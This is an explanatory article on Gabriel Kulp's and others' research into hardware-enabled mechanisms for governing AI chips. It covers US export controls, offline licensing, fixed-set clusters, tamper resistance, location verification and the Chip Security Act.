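# Gabriel Kulp on hardware-enabled mechanisms for governing AI chips

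## Gabriel Kulp's career and the export-control problem he took up

Gabriel Kulp is a hardware security researcher who works on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs), which are features of an AI chip or related hardware that enforce or verify a rule about the chip's use. He was the lead author of a January 2024 working paper on HEMs from RAND, a US policy research organization, and he now runs Intelligence Security Laboratories (ISL), a nonprofit that builds and tests security for AI data centers. The United States uses export controls to keep advanced AI chips from China, but these controls act mostly at the moment of sale. Interest in HEMs grew out of this weakness, because a mechanism inside the chip would keep working after the sale, wherever the chip ended up. It is less clear whether the mechanism would withstand an owner determined to defeat it. Kulp and his co-authors first analyzed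 designs on paper, then drew on workshops and expert interviews for work published in 2025, and by 2026 were taking measurements in a laboratory.

### Career and main works

Kulp holds a master's degree in computer science. Sources list different employers for him because some predate his latest move. In December 2025, his profile at MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, listed him as a Technology and Security Policy Fellow at RAND and a PhD student in AI. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) state in a footnote to *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text* that Kulp did that research as a graduate student at Oregon State University and was an adjunct fellow at RAND as of February 2026. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, September 2026) gives ISL as his only affiliation. By November, MATS listed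 him as ISL's executive director and the RAND fellowship as a past position.

In its entry on f4.fund, ISL describes itself as a philanthropically funded charity in Washington, DC, and its approach as "closer to avionics or reactor control than enterprise software". Much of its research concerns side channels, which are ways that hardware unintentionally leaks information, for instance through its power draw or radio emissions.

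Nearly all of Kulp's published work has co-authors, and on several papers someone else is the lead author. The main ones are:

- *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (RAND, January 2024), by Kulp, Daniel Gonzales, Everett Smith, Lennart Heim and three others. It is a design study of offline licensing, in which a chip needs a renewable digital license to keep running at full capacity, and of the fixed set, a group of chips that communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside.
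- O'Gara, Kulp, Hodgkins and colleagues (2025), *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a report on what HEMs could do for AI policy.
- *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (RAND, 2025), by Mauricio Baker, Kulp, Oliver Marks, Miles Brundage and Heim, a framework with six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI development and deployment.
- The February 2026 paper with Amir Nuriyev, on reconstructing text from a record of which parts of a language model processed it.
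- The September 2026 paper with Simone Gargiulo, on telling from a chip's power draw whether it is training a model.

### What the United States controls, and why

An export control requires a seller to get a government license before sending certain goods to certain places or customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American system and sorts items by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). ECCN 3A090 covers advanced computing chips, which BIS identifies by performance. ECCN 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain a chip at or above the 3A090 level, so buyers can't avoid the controls by importing the chip inside a server. BIS introduced these controls in October 2022 and rewrote them a year later.

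The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) gave military reasons for the controls in its October 2023 revision. It linked the chips to supercomputing and AI that could help in designing weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. It wrote that China wants such chips for AI models that would help its armed forces overtake those of the United States and allied countries. BIS also wrote that it did not want to undercut American technology leadership or interfere unduly with trade.

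The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS would presume approval for the other listed destinations, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country. The rule also covered some foreign-made chips produced with American technology or software.

### How the controls lose their grip

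An export license governs a chip's shipment, but what happens to the chip afterward depends on people the US government may never deal with. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe the sales channels in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Some customers buy directly from the chip's designer and some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, while other chips pass through a few large distributors to a network of small resellers around the world.

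Nvidia and the server builders are liable when a reseller or later buyer diverts chips only if they had "knowledge" that the diversion was planned. Suspicious signs create a duty to ask questions, and a seller may not deliberately avoid finding out. A foreign reseller that diverts the chips does break American law, which still applies to the goods abroad, but enforcing the law there is harder. BIS can impose civil penalties on its own, but a criminal case needs an indictment and extradition, and tracing the chips may require access to company records and sites that only a foreign government can provide.

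BIS is also short of money and works with outdated technology. Its license applications and export filings show what has gone to a customer over time, but most buyers are not required to keep an inventory, so an inspector may arrive without a reliable list of what should be in the building. Inspectors can also be deceived. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines already on their way to China, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

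*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites analysts' rough estimate that more than a million Nvidia chips have reached China through gray markets since October 2022. Nvidia had intentionally downgraded those chips, so the figure is a poor guide to how many top-end chips reached China.

A Chinese company can also rent time on chips in another country instead of importing them. Unlike smuggling, rental can leave every chip where its license allows. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, describe cloud rental as a path of least resistance for restricted buyers, some of whom hide behind intermediaries.

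### The controls in late 2026

The US loosened its chip export controls in one respect during 2026 and tightened them in others. On January 13, BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips, which are a step below the company's best, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. According to Tang and Tran, an applicant must certify that the sale will not materially delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity from American customers, and total shipments to China may not exceed half of the equivalent shipments for US use. The exporter must also identify downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorized remote access. The chips must pass through a US testing laboratory, which lets the government collect a 25 percent tariff. Some researchers thought these terms would let Chinese buyers have just under a million H200s.

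Trade began far more slowly. On July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Washington and Beijing were both slowing trade by approving shipments case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first limited deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August. Most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

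The most advanced chips remain off limits to China, and BIS has been closing indirect routes to them. On May 31 it confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need a license. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) also reports that Trump administration officials disputed whether any gap had existed.

Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a larger change, a rule that took effect on November 19. The rule requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another arms-embargoed country. It also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers. Overseas data centers with Chinese customers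 must now identify their end users, according to Didi Tang's Associated Press article *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule followed suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies computing power to Chinese firms from Southeast Asian data centers, had diverted Nvidia chips to China. The Associated Press reports that the rule took effect at once, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay.

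Nearly all of these conditions depend on declarations about who the customer is, who owns it, and what it will do with the chips. Tang and Tran doubt that US officials can audit such statements well inside China, and they note that the H200 decision has renewed interest in HEMs for that reason. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require "chip security mechanisms" in 3A090 and 4A090 chips before export. In mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March 2026 House committee version, which counts periodic on-site audits as a chip security mechanism, so the bill could become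 law without requiring anything new inside a chip.

### The 2023 request for technical solutions

Three years earlier, BIS had asked about changing the chip itself. At the end of its October 2023 rule, it listed questions for public comment, with comments due by December 18. One question concerned customers who rent computing power to develop large AI models, the problem BIS returned to in November 2026. The next was headed "Developing technical solutions to exempt items otherwise classified under ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090". Kulp and his co-authors used that heading, with the abbreviation spelled out, as the subtitle of their January 2024 RAND paper.

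BIS worries about the training of very large AI models, which takes many chips working together, but 3A090 controls chips by their individual performance. A hospital or small laboratory that wants a few of these chips falls under the same rule as a company building a giant cluster. BIS therefore asked for ways to stop controlled chips from working together in large numbers. Chips with such a limit could then be exempt from the two categories.

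In its example, a product might contain up to 256 AI accelerators, along with ordinary processors and network cards, all communicating with one another at high speed. Traffic between that group and the outside could not exceed one gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Training a model across many groups requires constantly exchanging intermediate results, so a slow enough connection would largely prevent the groups from training one together. The owner could still train small or medium-sized models. To keep unauthorized devices out of the group, each device might identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, made with a secret key in a "tamperproof silicon root-of-trust".

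BIS wanted specific proposals that would be hard to circumvent, with estimates of their time to market, cost and commercial demand. The example only restricts how many chips can cooperate, and gives BIS no information about where they are or who is using them. It also depends entirely on the mechanism being tamperproof.

### How hardware enforces a rule

A modern phone already does much of what BIS described. Its maker uses a secret number, called a signing key, to add a digital signature to approved firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware and controls it before the operating system loads. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing even one character of the firmware makes the check fail. When the phone turns on, a small program fixed in the silicon checks the first piece of firmware, which checks the next, and so on up to the operating system.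 This process, called secure boot, can prevent a phone from starting with unapproved software, even if its owner wants to run it.

Nothing checks the first program in that chain. That program and the key it relies on are the phone's root of trust. All the other security checks assume that the root of trust works correctly, so an attacker who can change it can approve any program.

Many phones also have a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor whose contents the rest of the phone, including the operating system, cannot read. It is well suited to storing fingerprint data or payment keys. When a bank needs to check whether a phone is running approved software, the phone can send an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement about its identity, state or activity. The bank never inspects the phone directly, so how far it can trust the attestation depends on how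 well the signing key is protected.

An AI chip could use the same parts. Its firmware would contain the rule, secure boot would stop the owner from installing firmware without it, and attestation would let the manufacturer or a regulator check the firmware remotely. A post on the blog struct (2024) compares the scheme to digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films and games. The comparison is useful because in both cases the attacker may be the owner. A phone's owner usually wants its security to work, but the owner of an exported chip may be trying to break it in a laboratory, with no deadline.

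Hardware engineers distinguish several degrees of physical protection. A tamper-evident device shows visible traces of interference, like a broken seal on a medicine bottle. A tamper-resistant device makes interference too expensive for some attackers. A tamper-respondent device reacts to interference, for example by erasing its keys. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) describes an IBM security processor in a shell that senses intrusion and can trigger the chip to wipe its sensitive data and burn out internal fuses. This can protect the keys, but an attacker can still reach the circuit and study its design. Attackers also often have more than one copy of a chip, and the paper cites a successful attack on a security chip with strong tamper resistance. It recommends physical protection for devices with low to medium security requirements. A data center operator may own thousands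 of identical AI chips and could ruin many of them while learning how to open one.

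## The 2024 RAND design study: licensed chips and fixed clusters

Kulp and six RAND colleagues published their working paper on January 18, 2024, a month after the BIS comment period closed. According to the abstract, which appears in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper covers the export-control objectives that HEMs could support, the threats they might face, the ways an attacker might compromise them and possible protections. In its 81 pages, Kulp and his co-authors analyzed designs and threats but tested no hardware. They could therefore work out what a mechanism would do if its parts withstood an attack, but not whether the parts would withstand one.

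In the RAND paper, Kulp and his coauthors discussed two mechanisms, offline licensing and the fixed set. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues described both again in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They credit the RAND paper with the idea of the fixed set, the three parts of offline licensing, and a list of quantities a chip could count.

### The case for exempting a chip

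BIS had suggested exempting chips from export controls if they could not join a large training cluster. The same reasoning could justify exempting a chip that stopped working when a regulator withheld permission. Either exemption would let the manufacturer sell to more customers.

However, BIS would be replacing a control that acts before the sale with one that has to keep working for years in the buyer's building. Smugglers who get around an export ban gain one shipment at a time, but a buyer who found a flaw shared by all the exempt chips could unlock every one it owned, and the United States could not take them back. O'Gara and colleagues wrote, without giving a number, that confidence in HEMs might need to be "extremely high" before governments rolled back export controls, and that governments would probably still want several layers of defense.

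They thought HEMs could more feasibly keep the controls from spreading to more countries. If American officials suspected that chips were reaching China through a third country, they might extend the controls to that country. Good evidence of where the chips were could allow sales there to continue. The RAND abstract is similarly modest. It describes HEMs as supporting export-control objectives and does not propose replacing the controls with them.

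BIS does not appear to have granted any such exemption. When it loosened the rules for Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, it relied on sales caps, customer declarations and laboratory testing before shipment, none of which requires a new mechanism in the chip.

Demand for exempt chips is also uncertain. A chip that needs regular permission from a foreign government is a worse product than one that does not, especially for a Chinese company that expects relations with Washington to deteriorate. Tang and Tran found that even sales of ordinary H200s did not seem to be changing China's push to develop its own AI hardware.

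### Offline licensing

Offline licensing combines a license that sets how much work a chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The license is a small digital file, separate from the export license for the chip's sale. An owner can load it without connecting the chip to the internet, which matters to data centers that keep their machines offline for security. Intel already sells licenses that unlock extra features on some of its chips, through a service called Intel On Demand.

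The RAND paper left many of the details open. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, supplied a specific procedure, with advice from Kulp:

1. When the chip starts, secure boot checks the firmware, which includes the licensing code.
2. The chip looks in its permanent memory for an unused license. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute.
3. It checks the regulator's digital signature on the license, using a public key stored in the firmware. An owner who changed the allowance would invalidate the signature.
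4. It compares the device ID in the license with its own, so that an owner cannot use one license on a thousand chips.
5. It checks that the license ID is higher than that of any license it has already used, then records the new ID. This prevents the owner from loading the same license twice.
6. It adds the allowance to its meter and runs normally while the meter counts down. At zero it halts and looks for another license.

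Petrie's meter counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. A chip running at 1.5 GHz goes through 1.5 billion cycles a second, or about 3.9 × 10^15 in 30 days, so a license for that many cycles would last a month at full use. Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 cycles, enough for a little under eight days at that speed.

Shorter licenses limit how long a stolen or smuggled chip keeps working, but the chip has to permanently record more of them. One secure way to record used licenses is to burn tiny fuses, which nobody can restore, but Petrie estimated that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license used one fuse, a chip with a three-year life would need about 36 for monthly licenses and about 140 for eight-day licenses. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number each time it started and wait for the regulator to sign it. It would not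 need to remember old licenses, but it could not start without the regulator's reply.

In Petrie's basic version, switching off the chip erases whatever remains of the current license, which would cause some inconvenience even for owners who followed the rules. Saving that remainder would require memory that the chip could rewrite but the owner could not. An owner might stockpile licenses in case the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggested that, before issuing more licenses, regulators ask for attestations that the chip had used its earlier ones. O'Gara and colleagues suggested a secure clock that would make licenses expire on a set date.

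### What the meter should count

Clock cycles are only one possibility. The RAND paper also lists elapsed time and the time a chip has been switched on, along with quantities that reveal more about the kind of work the chip is doing. O'Gara and colleagues adapted the following list from it:

| Quantity | What it reflects |
|---|---|
| Floating-point arithmetic | High-accuracy matrix multiplication |
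| Integer arithmetic | High-speed matrix multiplication |
| Data moved to and from memory | Model weights, intermediate results and batches of training data |
| Data sent over fast chip-to-chip links, such as Nvidia's NVLink | Training or running a model across many chips |
| Data sent over PCIe, the chip's connection to the rest of the server | Saving copies of a model, loading data, training across many chips |
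| Energy | How heavily the owner is using the hardware |
| Clock cycles | How heavily the owner is using the hardware |

A cycle counter is simple, but it counts cycles the same way whether the chip is forecasting the weather or training a language model. Counting the data sent between chips would let a regulator restrict large-scale training more precisely. Throttling could also be selective, for example by slowing only memory transfers.

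Much of the counting hardware already exists. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites the RAND paper in noting that Nvidia's chips already count arithmetic operations and record how heavily their memory and links are used. Its authors therefore expect metering to add no more overhead than owners already tolerate. But users can reset ordinary performance counters, so a licensing meter would need more protection. Kulp and his RAND co-authors also suggested taking several readings and checking that they agree. Petrie added that the owner would have to lose something if they didn't, such as the rest of the current license.

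Even with a perfect meter, BIS would again be relying on applicants' declarations, because the owner of a smuggled chip could apply for a license under a false name. BIS would, however, get a new chance to refuse at each renewal. Petrie proposed surprise inspections, with no further licenses for any missing chips.

The signing key would also be very valuable, because anyone who stole it could write unlimited licenses. Requiring several regulators to sign each license would make theft harder. Chris Rohlf, writing on struct, describes a similar problem in software. If every chip shared one exploitable bug, an attacker could find it once and cheaply defeat them all, so he argues that the cost of an attack must rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. Petrie, citing the RAND paper, also prioritized stopping attacks that an owner could cheaply repeat on thousands of chips.

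### The fixed set

In the fixed set, the manufacturer chooses and assembles the chips in each group, or pod. A root of trust protects the pod's membership list. The chips test themselves for altered firmware or extra devices and shut down if they find any.

The pod's slow outside connection hinders training more when pods must exchange data more often. In a common form of large-scale training, a company puts copies of a model on many groups of chips, gives each group different data, and then combines the changes to the model that each group computes. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one group's changes come to 200 GB. Sending them takes 200 seconds at 1 GB/s, the limit in the BIS example, and about 0.2 seconds at 900 GB/s, the rated speed of the links between Nvidia H100 chips in a server. If each training step needed ten seconds of computation and the chips then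 had to wait for the data, chips on the slow connection would be computing less than 5 percent of the time.

This calculation assumes the groups combine their changes after every step. If they combined them once every 500 steps, they would compute for 5,000 seconds and wait for 200, wasting about 4 percent of their time. The groups' models diverge between exchanges, so this works only if the training method can combine them without losing too much quality. O'Gara and colleagues cite several 2024 projects on this kind of training and expect it to weaken limits on cluster size much more than it weakens licensing, because a licensed chip uses up its allowance wherever the other chips are.

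A regulator could respond by lowering the speed limit, but honest owners also need to move data out of their pods. At a hundredth of the speed, backing up the same 200 GB would take five and a half hours. The regulator would also have to keep revising the limit as training methods improved, which would be impossible if the limit were built permanently into the hardware.

Chips and network equipment in large clusters fail often enough that operators regularly replace them, and a pod that accepted only its original chips would shrink each time one failed. If 5 percent of chips failed each year, a pod of 256 would lose about 13 in the first year. The manufacturer could provide a secure way to add replacements, but an attacker would try to use it to add extra chips. Someone would also have to approve each replacement, possibly for years after the sale. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement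 as an open research question.

An attacker might need to compromise only a few chips, which could act as a bridge and carry the combined changes between pods that are supposed to be separate. Where no shared bug exists, this could take much less effort than defeating offline licensing, which requires breaking every chip. An owner could also avoid the restricted links by sending data through PCIe and the server's main processor, though more slowly. As a defense, each chip could encrypt everything it sends to other chips, with only approved members receiving the keys. The H100 already has encryption hardware for PCIe but would probably need more for NVLink.

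O'Gara and colleagues also describe replacing the permanent pod with an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip may communicate with. The chips identify one another cryptographically, and a trusted authority can raise or lower the cap. This makes repairs and policy changes easier, but an attacker who can forge the authority's instructions can also raise the cap.

Offline licensing and the fixed set would suit different buyers. A smuggled pod keeps working at its normal size and can run a model that someone else trained, so a fixed set does little against theft or harmful use of existing models. But nobody can switch the pod off from abroad, so a buyer who would never accept a monthly license might accept a limit on cluster size.

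### Four related proposals

Petrie's version of offline licensing was meant to save time. New hardware would take two to four years, but Petrie estimated that a firmware update could bring licensing to existing chips within a year. The chips would need secure boot, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and secure permanent memory. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has all three, though they do not show how much of that memory is free.

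Owners of chips already sold would have to install the update, however, and would have little reason to do so voluntarily. Petrie suggested requiring the update by law or making it a condition of easier export terms on future purchases. If the manufacturer ever signed a flawed version of the firmware, an owner who refused all later updates could exploit the flaw indefinitely. Petrie accepted that the design would remain open to physical attack, but expected such attacks to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

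CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), published ten days before the RAND paper, proposes a security module on every high-performance data center AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current license from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS estimated that leading firms could build this in 18 months to four years, with physical security as the hardest part. To help fund the work, it suggested that the Commerce Department promise access to export markets in return for specific security features, for instance by relaxing the presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China. This is a weaker form of the exemption argument, because BIS would still review the sales.

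The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is more ambitious. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) describe a separate secure processor that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, with both inside an enclosure that disables the chip if someone breaks in. Since all data passes through the secure processor, it could enforce many rules. For example, it could add up the computation that had gone into a model and block any step that would take the total over a limit.

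A set number of agreed parties would have to sign each change to the rules, so no single government could impose one. Chips might need an update every three months to keep running, but an owner who disliked the new rules could return permanently to basic ones, such as a maximum cluster size. Petrie and colleagues based the cluster-size limit on the RAND study's "fixed set" design, with two useful changes. Owners could form their own small clusters after purchase and make fast backups that only the same cluster could decrypt.

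The group was confident that some version of flexHEG was technically feasible, but did not know whether it could be secure enough without making the chips much less cost-effective. It was also building a demonstration model from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, though this model was not meant to meet the full security requirements. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) see the design's most distinctive advantages in international governance, where rival governments might accept a mechanism that none of them controlled alone. The RAND paper started instead from the needs of American export control.

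Unprotected chips complicate all these designs. Rohlf argues that the mechanism gives no protection unless every chip covered by the export controls has it, because an adversary will use the chips that don't. That goes too far, since a restricted chip still adds less to a buyer's capabilities than an unrestricted one. But Petrie and colleagues make the related point that a cluster limit has little purpose if it is smaller than the clusters people can already build from unprotected chips.

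rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a 2025 proposal, turns the exemption argument around. It would leave existing controls in place and tighten them for less secure chips. In countries that BIS trusted less or suspected of diverting chips, buyers could get fewer ordinary chips without a license than before. They could still get up to the original limit of 1,700 if the additional chips had a "High Security" certificate from BIS and its partner agencies. Fixed sets and offline licensing are among the example mechanisms. Exporters would report regularly on whether certified chips still met the terms. If a certified mechanism failed, a buyer would have no more chips than the old limit allowed, so BIS could try the idea with less confidence than a full exemption would demand.

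| Design | What it enforces | New hardware | Who holds the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND offline licensing | The chip slows or stops when its allowance runs out | Protected meters, memory and throttling | A license provider, still to be chosen |
| RAND fixed set | Fast communication only within the group | A root of trust and protected links | The manufacturer at assembly, and perhaps someone to approve replacements |
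| Petrie's firmware licensing | The chip halts when its allowance runs out | None, if the chip has the three security features | The regulator for licenses, the manufacturer for firmware |
| CNAS security module | The chip stops without current firmware and any required license | A hardened module on each chip | The manufacturer or a regulator |
| flexHEG, from Petrie and colleagues | Rules that the parties can change | A secure processor and protective enclosure | A quorum of agreed parties |
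| rebuilding.tech certification | Security goals, which different mechanisms could meet | Depends on the mechanism | Depends on the mechanism; BIS and its partners issue certificates |

Licensing has developed more slowly than Petrie hoped in 2024. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative, and judged that hardware-enforced licensing still needed research and development.

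## Expert workshops on tampering, location checks and political feasibility

In April 2024, three months after RAND published the design study, it held a virtual workshop where Kulp and his colleagues asked 13 outside experts which HEM designs looked practical. Kulp, Siu and Heim reported in June 2025 that no single mechanism would be enough and that narrow designs looked more feasible than ambitious ones. They also raised the idea of making HEMs a condition of deals to sell chips.

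A second workshop, in August 2024, brought together researchers from hardware security, machine learning and policy. It led to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, published in May 2025, which covers four mechanisms. Two, offline licensing and limits on cluster size, came from the RAND study. The other two were location verification and a way for companies to prove what they had done with their chips. To provide that proof, each chip would count its own computation and sign the result, so a regulator could check how much computation had gone into a model.

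These mechanisms depend on one another. A company that trained a model on 20,000 chips could hand over accurate, signed counts from only 10,000 of them, so the regulator would also need to know which chips had worked together. A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not who is renting it.

Workshops like these are good at finding problems early but poor at estimating how likely a design is to fail. If one specialist in 50 knew of a flaw that would defeat a mechanism, a randomly chosen panel of 13 would have about a 77 percent chance of including none of those specialists. Organizers also don't choose at random, and they tend to invite people already interested in the subject. Kulp and Petrie, who wrote the August workshop's report with eight others, had both worked on licensing designs. A discussion also can't show how long a chip would withstand attacks in a laboratory.

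### The owner as attacker

Most hardware security research is about protecting a chip's user from someone else, such as a thief who wants payment keys. With HEMs, the likely attacker is the owner, who has physical access to the chip. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want researchers to retest even familiar parts, including secure memory and trusted execution environments.

An owner might try to disable the mechanism, falsify the measurements it relies on, or copy a private key so another device could respond in the chip's place. Owners might also take products apart and recombine the components. Reports in November 2023 described assembly lines converting consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centers. Equipment for examining and altering chips is getting cheaper, and chip manufacturers need much of the same equipment to find faults in their own products.

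How much protection a chip needs depends on what its owner would risk. O'Gara and colleagues use three categories from CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*:

- In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery.
- In a covertly adversarial context, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery.
- In an openly adversarial context, they will spend very large sums and don't care who finds out.

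A cloud company that depends on American suppliers might belong in one of the first two categories. Tamper-evident chips could deter it if inspectors visited and the company had something to lose. But no American inspector will ever see a broken seal on a chip smuggled into a Chinese military laboratory, so that chip has to resist tampering or disable itself.

One way to do this is to put the chip in a sealed enclosure with sensors. A fine electrical mesh can detect a break in the wall, and radio waves sent around the inside will travel differently if someone opens it. The chip could then wipe its sensitive data, as IBM's security processor does, or destroy its own silicon.

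These sensors need electricity, so a chip could be vulnerable while in storage or transit. Batteries or a continuous power supply during shipping would help. Another option is to derive an encryption key from the enclosure. Small manufacturing differences make each enclosure electrically unique, and the device can measure them to calculate the key. When the power is off, there is no stored key to steal. Damaging the enclosure changes these measurements, so the device calculates the wrong key and its encrypted data stays unreadable.

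Engineers developed much of this technology for smart cards and other small, low-power devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and its enclosure must let that heat escape without leaving an opening for tampering. The enclosure also keeps out the technicians who would normally repair the hardware.

False alarms could be just as troublesome. If each chip had one false alarm every thousand years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would still have about 100 a year, or two a week. That might be tolerable if an alarm only sent a message to a technician. But an alarm that shut down the chip could interrupt a training run, and one that destroyed the chip would be more expensive still, so sensors that trigger more severe responses need to be more reliable.

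O'Gara and colleagues suggest that frequent replacement would limit the damage from a successful attack. If data centers replace their chips every two or three years and manufacturers fix the known flaws each time, attackers have to keep starting again. This helps with chips sold later, but a buyer who has already unlocked thousands of older chips can go on using them.

### Checking where a chip is

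Verifying a chip's location is a narrower task than controlling what the chip does. A server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable message over the internet. The chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the chip's reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled for at most five milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in southern China, which is about 2,000 km away. Timing replies to several servers gives a circle around each one, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

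Real connections take indirect routes and get congested, so a chip in Singapore might take 25 milliseconds to answer the same server. That reply would show only that the chip is within 2,500 km, which no longer excludes China. Delays can only make the circle bigger, so the regulator can ask again, and a single fast reply is enough to rule out China. If none comes, O'Gara and colleagues suggest the regulator could assume the worst. An owner therefore gains nothing by answering slowly, but an honest owner with a bad connection may come under suspicion.

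A stolen key is much worse. If an owner copied the chip's private key to another device near the server, that device could send prompt, correctly signed replies while the real chip was in another country. To the regulator, those replies would look like excellent evidence of compliance. The timing method is simple, but it needs the same protection against tampering as the more ambitious mechanisms.

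Unusually fast replies can also cause errors. To locate a chip more precisely, a regulator might assume that signals travel at the typical speed of internet traffic, which is well below the fiber limit of 200 km per millisecond. A chip with a faster connection than usual would then seem closer than it was. Using the fiber limit instead avoids this mistake but makes the circles larger. Radio signals travel about 50 percent faster than signals in fiber, so a regulator who allowed for them would have to widen the 1,000 km circle to 1,500 km.

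Attackers could also interfere with the servers, for example by corrupting their clocks or overwhelming them with traffic. Using many well-protected servers would reduce this risk, and O'Gara and colleagues cite one protocol that still works if some servers are compromised. Data centers that stay off the internet for security would need another method. Satellite signals could be more accurate near borders, but owners would have to install antennas, and ordinary GPS is easy to fake.

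Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Light in fiber takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles and back. That accuracy is more than enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not enough to distinguish neighboring buildings.

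### An outside assessment in 2026

The April 2026 taxonomy by Ansari, of the University of Chester in England, provides a check on these judgments from outside Kulp's group. Ansari sorted the 20 mechanisms by whether they monitor chips, verify claims or enforce rules, and rated each by its most advanced publicly documented version. Mechanisms were rated "currently deployable" if a working prototype or product existed, and "requires R&D" if they were technically plausible but had no working prototype.

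The results broadly agree with the workshops. Ansari found that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty, such as on-chip computation meters and enforcement built into hardware, were also the least mature. Meters required R&D, and Ansari cites a CNAS estimate that they would need another four years after development to become common enough. Even with the shortest development time CNAS gave, they would not reach that point until about 2032 if work began now.

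Ansari also compared three ways to build a meter. Adapting Nvidia's existing performance counters would be cheapest but would offer the weakest protection. Petrie has proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, which would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but no single enclosure would protect them all. One processor in a sealed enclosure, as in flexHEG, is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure.

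Ansari rated software that recognizes AI training as deployable in cooperative data centers, where it has identified training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody had systematically tested it against owners who disguised their work, and Ansari rated it only as near-term for that use.

Ansari worked from published literature, including the RAND study and Petrie's proposals, and did not test any hardware, so the taxonomy relies on much of the same evidence. Ansari makes a useful argument that governance hardware should be tamper-evident, like the seals and monitoring used by international nuclear inspectors, but need not be impossible to break. This standard is more achievable for countries that have agreed to inspections, but it does not help with smuggled chips, whose owners have not agreed to inspections.

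### The Chip Security Act

Congress has focused on location, but successive versions of the Chip Security Act have required less of the chip. The bill text in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that chips for export be "outfitted with" mechanisms that "implement location verification". An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2025) posted that August extended the deadline to a year and required only a mechanism that "permits" location verification.

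The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to the bill record in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. Audits and attestations don't give the government an automatic check on where a chip is, though they may still be worth having. The budget office expected BIS to need only ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

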